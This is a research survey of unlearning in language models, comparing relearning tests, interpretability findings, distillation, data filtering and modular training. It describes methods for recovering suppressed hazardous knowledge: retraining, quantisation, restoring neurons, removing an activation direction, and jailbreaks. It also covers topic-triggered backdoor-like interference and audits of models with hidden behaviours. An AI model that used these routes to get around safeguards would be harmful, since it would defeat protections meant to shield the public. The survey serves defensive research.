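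Qian and colleagues tested whether the capability comes back in Zephyr-7B-beta, using random thirds of WMDP. They retrained the model on either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text about the same material. The table shows the model's accuracy, naming the part used for retraining first and the part used for testing second.

| Retrained on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
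|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C → B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

Retraining on C with questions left accuracy on A almost at guessing. Retraining on ordinary text was a stronger test. It reduced layering's advantage from 17 points to 14 in the first row, from 10 to 4 in the second and from 5 to 2 in the third. In the last row, layering made recovery slightly easier. Layered SimNPO gave more even protection. After retraining on text, it lowered accuracy from 55% to 47% for C → A and from 54% to 40% for A → C, though all four scores are well above guessing.

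Random parts of WMDP may share information, and a text about one part may cover facts from another. Some of the accuracy could therefore come from new learning, although this should affect the ordinary and layered models alike. The model must tell apart 3 pairs of parts when there are three parts and 45 when there are ten, and each stage needs careful tuning. A developer could put the most dangerous knowledge in the first part, but this would not help against someone who already has examples of it.

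### Flat loss landscapes

Sharpness-aware training approaches relearning as a movement of the weights. After unlearning, the forget loss is low at the weights the model has reached, but it may rise steeply a short distance away. If it does, a little fine-tuning is enough to bring the knowledge back. Fan and colleagues therefore train the model to keep the forget loss low throughout a small region around its weights. At each step, the program shifts the weights by a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, then trains against the loss at the shifted point. For small ρ, this loss is approximately

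forget loss + ρ × length of the forget loss's gradient

Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1.0, but the gradient has length 10 at the first and 2 at the second. With ρ = 0.01, the losses become 1.10 and 1.02, so training selects the second, where the loss surface is flatter. The guarantee is only local, because the loss does not constrain what happens when retraining moves the weights much further than ρ.

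Fan and colleagues report that this made unlearned models more resistant to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and to jailbreaks. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much less consistent benefit when they applied Deeb and Roger's test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, retrained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. In the table, SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, and MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the original ones. The last two additions, CIR and MCU, belong to the next explanation.

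| Method | MMLU | WMDP cyber after unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| NPO | 60.6% | 23.9% | 57.1% |
| NPO + SAM | 60.1% | 27.7% | 57.7% |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + SAM | 52.7% | 28.3% | 53.5% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + SAM | 58.0% | 25.6% | 47.4% |
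| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Retraining returned the NPO model to the original model's score with or without SAM. SAM improved the result for RMU by one point and for MLP Breaking by about eight, but it lowered MLP Breaking's MMLU score by four points. The different model and subject may explain part of the contrast with Fan and colleagues, but the gain from SAM does not hold for every method in this test.

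### Changes to the dominant components

Xiao and colleagues (May 2026) look for the cause in the model's activations, the vectors that each layer computes for a piece of text. These vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds the directions and ranks them by variance, and in Llama-3.1-8B the first few accounted for most of the total. When the researchers unlearned with gradient ascent, most of the change was along these dominant directions. Relearning then reversed the change along them, often by more than 90%, while changes along the minor directions were harder to reverse.

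A simplified model of training, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives the share of the change that relearning reverses in each direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp( −c × variance × number of steps )

where c is a constant. If the product inside the exponential is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change there. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the product is 0.03 and relearning reverses only 3%. By this formula, a hundred times as many steps would reverse 95% there too. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument that it would not happen in practice, because the updates along minor directions differ from text to text and tend to cancel.

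Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so training has to change the minor ones. The table also includes CIR, an earlier technique that removes the dominant components from the weight updates instead. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered the score after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%, and adding MCU lowered it further to 31.6%, with MMLU almost unchanged. For RMU, CIR lowered the score by about four points and MCU by about seven more. Two techniques built on the same idea helped both methods, which is good evidence for the explanation.

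Xiao and colleagues also emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which MCU reduced from 17.0 points to 5.7 for MLP Breaking. Half of that reduction came from weaker initial forgetting, which raised the score before retraining from 20.2% to 25.9%. The score after retraining is the better measure, and at 31.6% it is much nearer to guessing than to the original 57.6%. This gain holds under a test that NPO, RMU and SAM failed. Retraining on ordinary text would be a useful next test, because it weakened layered unlearning.

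The explanations overlap because each involves something that many forgotten examples share: a stock phrase, a single inhibiting mechanism or a dominant direction. If unlearning mainly changes what the examples share, reversing the change for a few of them will reverse it for the others.

### Lower numerical precision

Recovery might not require training. To save memory, people often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to a small number of allowed values. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.032 to 0.034. Both round to 0.03, so the change disappears. If this happened to every weight, the quantised model would be identical to a quantised copy of the original and have all the same knowledge.

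When unlearning moves weights by 0.002 and the allowed values are 0.01 apart, about one weight in five rounds to a different value than it would have in the original model, and the other four round to the same value. Gentle unlearning, with a low learning rate or a strong KL penalty, tends to keep the changes small, which increases the risk that rounding will undo them. Larger changes would be more likely to survive rounding but also more likely to damage other abilities.

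This arithmetic shows how knowledge could return but not how much does, since the few weights that keep their changes may be the ones that matter. Measuring the amount requires comparing the quantised treated model with a quantised original, because rounding alone lowers scores. Developers should run forgetting tests on every compressed version they plan to release, since users might restore the knowledge unintentionally.

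### Models behind an interface

Defenders of suppression can reply that most of these tests assume an attacker who has the weights. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot retrain or quantise it, so suppression would work as well as removal against that person if it made the knowledge hard enough to reach. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removal, but they worry that developers tend to overestimate how well suppression holds because nobody can try every prompt. RMU, for example, resisted many automated jailbreaks before people broke it with prompts they wrote by hand.

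The reply therefore depends on how well the suppression withstands questioning, and Gupta and colleagues' results are discouraging, even allowing for their judge's errors. The reply also fails if the company lets customers fine-tune the model. Yoon and colleagues note that a provider can reject training data on a forbidden topic but will find it harder to spot harmless data that resembles the forgotten text only in form.

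Once a developer publishes the weights, the reply no longer applies. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, no standard benchmark yet tests unlearned models against an adversary who has the weights and adapts to the method used. Until one exists, a developer who wants to publish a model can at least report its score after retraining on independent facts. This applies whether the developer edited an existing network or trained a new one by distillation or on filtered data.

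## Inspection of the network's internals

Recovery tests can show that suppressed knowledge was still in the weights, but not what kept it out of the answers. To find that out, researchers record the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and compare them with those of the original model. They can also change some activations directly and see whether the answer changes. Neither method involves further training, so they avoid much of the dispute over whether relearning tests recover suppressed facts or teach them to the model again.

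In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this approach on public models that other developers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and published it in November 2026 on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*, which is used for research notes and early findings, so the results are preliminary.

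### What a neuron adds

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually several dozen. For each token, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the scores for the next token.

Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, which depends on the text so far. Its contribution to the running vector is then

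contribution = activation × output vector

A neuron's output vector is part of the network's weights and is the same for every text. If the vector raises the score of the word "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation, an activation of 4 raises that score by 2, and an activation of zero has no effect.

Most researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons, because the texts that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. In 2023, Anthropic gave the example of a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, according to a Chinese news report on the research (凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026). But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to understand from what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about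 John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Disabling that neuron to remove a fact about hacking could also damage an answer about the Bible, which shows why precise deletion is difficult. Single facts are also spread over many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete the fact. When they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered with Borges, another Latin American writer. A model that has really lost a fact may therefore give a plausible wrong answer, as the retrained models do on TOFU.

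Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates vectors from the middle of the network into words, to see what a neuron contributes. Its readings are imperfect because it averages over many positions in text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Experiments that change the neurons and observe the effect are therefore better evidence than the words alone.

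### The probability of the answer's text

Shone and Dunlap studied unlearning in 23 models, using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the usual test, where models answer with a letter from A to D, accuracy had fallen towards the level of guessing while general performance held up. They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose the right answer is C, and an unlearned model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.24. The usual test marks the question as wrong because A is the most likely letter. The other test puts the text of each answer after the question and gives average log-probabilities per token of −2.4, −2.6, −1.5 and −2.3. The text of C is about 2.2 times as likely per token as the next best, so the model still distinguishes the right answer from the others, and the training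 has only broken the link between the answer and its letter.

Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. A model that ranked the answers at random would put the right one first a quarter of the time. However, the wording of some questions may give away the answer, and choosing questions the original model got right favours these. Running the same test on a model trained without cybersecurity text would show how much of the result depends on wording.

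Ranking the right answer highly is also easier than giving practical help with an attack. The program supplies the answer, and the model only has to find it more likely than three alternatives. An attacker needs a model that can produce the information on its own, combine it with other facts and adapt it to a particular target. Infobae notes that the study did not test whether the models could do this. Gupta and colleagues came closer to ordinary use when they questioned models trained on TOFU, because the models had to write out most of their answers, but those answers were about fictional writers.

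### Interference and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap found two main mechanisms behind the low scores. In the first, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text after unlearning, but stay weak on other text. The output of these neurons acts as noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour switched on by a trigger, which here is the topic of cybersecurity. The methods that did best on the standard test worked this way.

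The usual combination of a forget loss and a retain loss allows a model to suppress harmful text without deleting the facts behind it. A neuron that fires only on cybersecurity text adds noise on the forget set, which makes the harmful text less likely. It changes almost nothing on the retain set, so it barely increases a KL penalty there. Neither loss further rewards deleting the facts.

The benchmark may even favour interference over deletion. Developers train the model to forget one collection of documents, then test it on questions that may depend on facts from elsewhere. A method that deleted only the facts in those documents could leave the model able to answer questions that depend on other facts. A trigger that responds to the whole topic lowers the score on all the questions. This may be why the researchers suspect, according to Infobae, that a method that truly erased dangerous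 information might do badly on current tests.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR mostly showed the second mechanism, in which the model appears to compute the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. For example, the right answer might score 5 points higher than the others in the middle layers, and then the last layers subtract 8 from its score. Someone who sees only the output could not tell this model from one that never computed the answer.

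The neurons involved in late suppression had been active on all kinds of text before unlearning. 凤凰网 reports that training raised their activations by a factor of 3 to 50, and several hundred for TAR. The disruption therefore affected ordinary text as well as text about cybersecurity. This fits the results of Fan and colleagues, who found that NPO and TAR damaged open-ended writing more than RMU did. They had grouped TAR with the methods that disrupt internal activations, but by this account its effect is closer to that of gradient ascent.

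Interference leaves ordinary abilities mostly intact, and a user who can only send prompts may find it hard to ask about cybersecurity without triggering it. Late suppression damages other abilities more and leaves the answer in the middle layers, where anyone with the weights could try to read it.

### Undoing the change

If an answer has only been suppressed, undoing a small part of the unlearning should bring it back. In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed right answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons as a control had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on which neurons were restored, not just on making the model slightly more like the original.

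Restoring a few dozen neurons from the original model probably brought answers back mainly by removing what was blocking them. The restored neurons could also have carried some of the lost knowledge, but this probably explains little of the result. They are only about one in ten thousand of the model's neurons, and deleting a single test fact usually took at least 44 neurons, so they are unlikely to have held all the answers that came back.

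A related experiment avoids this objection. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' activations in a common direction, and Shone and Dunlap removed the activations' component in that direction. For models treated with two of the unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer then ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. A single direction shared by all the questions can't specify which of four answers is right for each one, so the rest of the network must still have contained that information.

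The starting shares of 32% to 47% are below half, so if they come from the same questions as the main result, these models were among the nine in which the right answer did not usually rank first. The count of 14 would then underestimate how many of the 23 models kept the knowledge, because some models can fail both this test and the text test and still recover most of the answers.

These findings weaken Li and colleagues' argument that jailbreaks cannot extract anything from an unlearned model. In announcing WMDP, they reported that a method called CUT reduced scores on the benchmark to chance and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. Jailbreaks easily extracted hazardous knowledge from the base model but not from the treated one. If this is the same CUT that Shone and Dunlap tested, all these results are compatible with a model that still has most of the answers.

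Restoring neurons is more useful for diagnosing a model than for attacking it, because it requires a copy of the original model, and anyone with that copy doesn't need the unlearned one. Removing a direction might be more practical for an attacker, who would only need a way to estimate the direction.

### Refusals and safety neurons

Ordinary safety training also seems to act through a small part of the network. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified "safety neurons", about 5% of the total, in several language models. The researchers used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a network with those recorded in another. Patching only the safety neurons restored over 90% of the models' safety performance on sets of harmful prompts, without affecting their general ability.

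If changing the activations of one neuron in twenty accounts for most of the safer behaviour, safety training can work without erasing what the other neurons hold. The experiment measured safe behaviour but did not test for hazardous facts, so it cannot show that they remained. The neurons most important for safety overlapped substantially with those most important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns. This gives a physical reason for the trade-off between them in many of the training experiments, because moving the shared neurons towards one pattern moves them away from the other.

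Refusal could also lower a WMDP score without any loss of knowledge. It does not seem to be the main explanation for NPO, whose models repeated meaningless tokens in Fan and colleagues' tests, but it is more plausible for models trained to decline or to claim ignorance. One way to check would be to find the activation direction associated with refusal, as SafeSteer does, and remove it instead of adding it. If the WMDP score recovered, refusal had been masking the knowledge. If the score stayed low, the knowledge might be gone, or one of the other two mechanisms might be masking it.

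### How reliable the readings are

Shone and Dunlap also tested their tools on models whose training they knew. They collected 68 small add-ons that fine-tune a model: 58 produced a hidden behaviour and 10 were controls. Some of the models gave hints about a secret word but never said it, much as a suppressed model has information that it does not state. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, without information about their training.

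| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's output only | 40% |
| Output, plus steering the model along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron readings added 14 points, according to figures from 凤凰网, but a quarter of the audits still missed the hidden behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of the training, so the grades may share some of the auditor's mistakes. In another test, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

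It is also unclear how well such methods work on larger networks. The unlearned models were public ones, not Anthropic's commercial systems, and frontier models have millions of neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a separate attempt to interpret neurons. In it, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 70% of the neurons sampled from GPT-2 XL, an older model, had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that even if people can understand part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it.

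That objection matters more for claims of removal than for claims of suppression. An incomplete picture of the network does not undermine the result when an intervention restores the right answers. But if no intervention restores them, the knowledge may still be in a part of the network that nobody has examined, so the study does not show that the remaining models lost their knowledge. Inc. Russia points out that the study also does not prove that complete removal is impossible, because its results apply only to the models and methods tested.

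Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap think a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that lies outside the data it is trained to forget. They suggest separating dangerous information from the rest during initial training.

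## Experiments that train a new network: distilled, filtered or modular

Training a new network takes far more compute than fine-tuning an existing one, so it only makes sense if fine-tuning cannot remove a capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can by using KL training to match the outputs of a model that never learned the unwanted skill, which is the best target such training could have.

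### Copying a clean model

The unwanted skills were harmless, which made it easy to train a clean model for comparison. In the language experiment, the unwanted skill was Korean. A network with 100 million weights trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while a clean network of the same design trained on the English alone. In the arithmetic experiment, the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. A network with 300 million weights trained on English text mixed with equations and word problems covering all four operations. Its clean counterpart got extra English instead of the multiplication and division problems.

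Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each original model, as a student, to match the clean model's next-token probabilities, with forward KL as the loss. The training text included the unwanted material, so the student learned to predict Korean as badly as the clean model did. They trained a second student in the same way, starting from random weights. Both students' divergence from the clean model fell almost to zero.

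In the relearning test, the researchers trained all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and reported results for the rate that worked best for the attacker at each point in training. The student that started as the original model regained the skill quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the clean model.

The two students had almost the same outputs, so the difference must come from their weights. This is strong evidence that training on outputs suppresses a skill without removing it, because ordinary unlearning has a much worse target. Short training does not explain the result, since training in the language experiment covered a full pass through the pretraining data. Once the outputs match, the gradient of the KL loss is close to zero, so the loss barely changes the weights, even if they still encode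 the skill. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the result extends Deeb and Roger's findings on separate facts to broad skills, which their test could not measure.

### Unlearning before distillation

Developers rarely have a clean model to copy, so Unlearn-and-Distill uses an unlearned model as the teacher instead. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then trains a randomly initialised student of the same design to match this teacher. The student trains on the unlabelled pretraining data, which includes Korean, but the teacher predicts Korean so badly that the student can learn little of the language from it.

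Lee and colleagues tried three teachers, each trained to unlearn with a different method: GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt pushes predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token. In both experiments, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the clean model. In arithmetic, the weakest student came from the RMU teacher, which got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. A student can therefore inherit both the loss of wanted skills and the traces of unwanted ones from its teacher.

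### Adding noise to the weights

Starting from random weights throws away everything the original network learned. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, throws away only part of it. After unlearning, the program damages a copy of the model:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

The noise comes from the distribution normally used to initialise networks. α sets the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. Suppose an unlearned weight is 0.50 and its noise value is 0.20. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the damaged weight is 0.200 + 0.012 = 0.212, so nearly all the change comes from shrinking the weight. If α and β are both 1, the weights are completely random and the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. The damaged copy then trains to match the unlearned model until it recovers 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the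 pretraining data once.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0% is the unlearned model without distillation and 100% is a model trained on filtered data. If these two models solved 90% and 50% of the multiplication problems after a relearning attack, an UNDO model that solved 70% would have a robustness of 50%. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55.

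At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, running it adds about a third to the compute for each step, so the percentages only roughly indicate the compute saved. UNDO also withstood 500 steps of relearning better than SAM, UNDIAL and RepNoise (which disrupts the network's internal representations of unwanted text).

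The WMDP results were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion weights, using an α of 0.25 and no noise. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average. Other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it showed in the smaller experiments.

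More damage might have made the model more robust, but the model could not recover from it. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After damage and distillation, it scored 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35, and 25%, the level of guessing, with α = 0.6. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's pretraining data, whereas an α of 0.6 had required about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. Their explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would require a much larger run.

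*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal account by one of the researchers, goes further and argues that robust unlearning with little compute is probably impossible. The weights a network learns for predicting text support many skills at once, so removing one skill means rebuilding much of the structure. By this argument, heavy damage to the network is necessary for removal but doesn't guarantee it. The experiments are consistent with this view but don't prove it. Xiao and colleagues didn't build a new network, yet their model's WMDP accuracy stayed fairly low after retraining. However, their retraining used only part of the benchmark's questions, which is a much weaker attack than 500 steps on millions of tokens.

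### Roger's objections

In a public discussion of the paper, Fabien Roger, who helped design the relearning test on held-out facts, questioned whether distilling an unlearned model differs much from filtering the data. He described RMU as roughly a rule that outputs noise when a text looks harmful and the original model's predictions otherwise. If so, distilling an RMU model is like filtering the data with a classifier hidden inside the model. A developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same few labelled examples and use it to skip the harmful tokens.

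Foote replied that a student learns from the teacher's predictions, not from the text, and that these predictions can reveal unwanted knowledge even when the text is harmless. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer filters out every sentence that mentions the first. In a remaining sentence about the second, the original model will give both cities a high probability, so a student distilled from it on the filtered text will learn both locations. Roger answered that an RMU teacher would probably leak the same information wherever it failed to produce noise, though he was only about 60% sure and nobody had tested this.

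One small experiment by the team suggests that filtering the original data resists relearning better than distilling an unlearned model. They made a model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a new student. The student was vulnerable to relearning, so an unlearned teacher can evidently pass on a skill that it no longer displays. The team would not have expected this vulnerability after filtering the original data.

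The team also argued that unlearning lets a developer respond to harmful behaviour after it appears. The developer can adjust the unlearning until the behaviour stops and only then distil, whereas a filter's effects can be seen only after training. Roger doubted that this check would be informative, because unlearning is shallow. A model that stops helping with bioweapons may still make useful predictions on the relevant pretraining text, and the student would learn from those predictions.

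Roger also objected that UNDO uses a lot of compute. Reaching 50% robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, when one might have hoped for near-complete robustness with 1%. The team replied that their attack was unusually strong, since even the clean model reached about 50% accuracy on the unwanted arithmetic when attacked. They added that companies already distil some models to make them cheaper to run, and that unlearning before distilling those models adds little compute. Roger accepted that a light version of UNDO could be a useful trial before a full distillation run.

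His objections weaken the claim that distillation needs far fewer labels than filtering, because a classifier can label most of the data automatically. They do not affect the finding that a matched model relearns quickly.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* relied on such automatic labels. O'Brien and colleagues first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers in the biology forget set of WMDP. A simple program then searched the pretraining data for documents with at least two of these terms. More than 91% of the documents had fewer than two and were kept. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents was applied to the rest, and those it classified as containing dangerous knowledge were removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

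They trained networks with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One network used all the data. Another used a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main data. A third used the classifier to filter data for the final stage of training, which kept more ordinary biology. Filtering had no noticeable effect on general ability.

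O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the usual test, the WMDP biology questions, which is far above guessing. They therefore used 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also used a separate version that scored the text of each answer without showing the model the other options, and the filtered models performed at chance on it. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored above chance, and filtering was less effective than circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The two approaches were therefore about equally effective before anyone attacked the weights.

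The main attack trained the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models protected by fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is what we would expect if the filtered models lacked that knowledge, because harmless text can only bring back hazardous knowledge that a model still has.

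Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both trained the model further and put the abstracts in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right paper may gain little from the model, because they can read the paper themselves. The risk is greater if the model can search for papers and combine them. A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to give trusted users the missing knowledge through a database.

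O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology test, so the results don't show whether a much stronger model could work out the missing facts from the biology it did learn. Results also depend on the filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Beneficial capabilities survived, but accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by only 33%, measured relative to random guessing, so the filter removed only part of the harmful capability.

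### Removable modules

Filtering produces a single model with fixed knowledge, so a company that wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that aims to get both versions from one training run. AE Studio, a software and AI alignment company, developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

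GRAM adds a small group of neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject. The output of these parts of the layer is

output = core(input) + Σ switchᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

Each switch is 1 if the module for subject i is active and 0 otherwise. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge should end up in the module. On general text, the program sometimes activates a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the modules for any subjects the model should not know.

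Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ratio for a forgotten subject stays above zero because general knowledge of language helps with any text. In a small experiment with children's stories, the ratio for topics with an active module was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. For one forgotten topic, the ratio was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

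The main experiment used networks with 800 million weights. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, retained subjects and forgotten subjects. GRAM needed one training run to produce the five versions that the researchers compared, while filtering needed five. With four modules, a developer can choose from 16 combinations. Virology performance stayed the same when all four modules were active.

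LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well as GRAM in this comparison, but they interfered with one another when combined. MaxEnt, applied after ordinary training, reduced performance on the targeted subjects, but a little fine-tuning restored most of it.

The recovery test was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They also trained networks from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap in performance between retained and forgotten subjects widened with size. Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but partly because half a million tokens is a smaller share of their training data. Roland and colleagues note in their research post of the same title that the larger models were still better at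 the forgotten subjects than the smaller ones.

GRAM stood out most when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, the ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The other two methods treated unlabelled virology as general text, so the main network learned it. GRAM kept all its modules active on unlabelled text, and a module that has begun to specialise may absorb much of what the model learns from similar text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a study of an earlier method of this kind, explains that larger models learn more from each example, so even a few mislabelled documents could teach them something dangerous. But real labelling errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier may consistently miss one kind of document, and GRAM has not been tested on errors of that kind.

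No released product appears to use GRAM. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* confirms that none of the company's production models uses it and says the company is "not sure" any ever will. AE Studio (2026) announced in August that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mentioned the research as a possible way to make open models safer, but named no product. The researchers measured only how well the networks predict text, not whether they can carry out harmful tasks, and they do not know whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap too much with general knowledge for any module or filter to isolate it.

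### Cost, labels and timing

The table compares UNDO, *Deep Ignorance* and GRAM.

| | UNDO | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60–80% of the steps of retraining at full robustness, after training the original model | One full training run per version, plus less than 1% for the filter | One training run for all versions, with a slightly larger network |
| Labels | Under 0.01% of the pretraining data | Automatic screening of every document; 198,184 labelled examples for the classifier | Subject labels on the training data; still worked with half of them missing |
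| When the developer must identify the harm | After training, before distillation | Before training | Before training |
| Relearning test | About 8 million tokens of Korean, 100 million weights | About 300 million tokens of biology, 6.9 billion weights | About 0.5 million tokens per subject, up to 5 billion weights |

Filtering has the best evidence of robustness, because its tests used the longest attack on the largest network. UNDO was nearly as robust as filtering in its own small experiments, but not on WMDP. GRAM looks cheapest for a company that needs many versions, but it is less useful to a company that wants to publish one safe model.

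The main advantage of distillation is that it can be applied to a finished model. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability after training, UNDO can start from the existing weights, while filtering and GRAM both require training again from the start. Reusing those weights is also UNDO's weakness, because damaging them less saves compute but leaves more of the old network in place.

### Redwood Research on distillation

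*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rates distillation-based safety techniques as "mildly to moderately promising". Redwood is mainly interested in removing bad motives from a powerful model by training a weaker, trusted student to imitate selected examples of its work. The same approach could control what the student knows. A developer may need broad data to make the original model capable, but can then have that model generate narrower data for the student. This could produce a capable student with little explicit knowledge of a dangerous subject, even if filtering that subject from the original data would have reduced performance too much.

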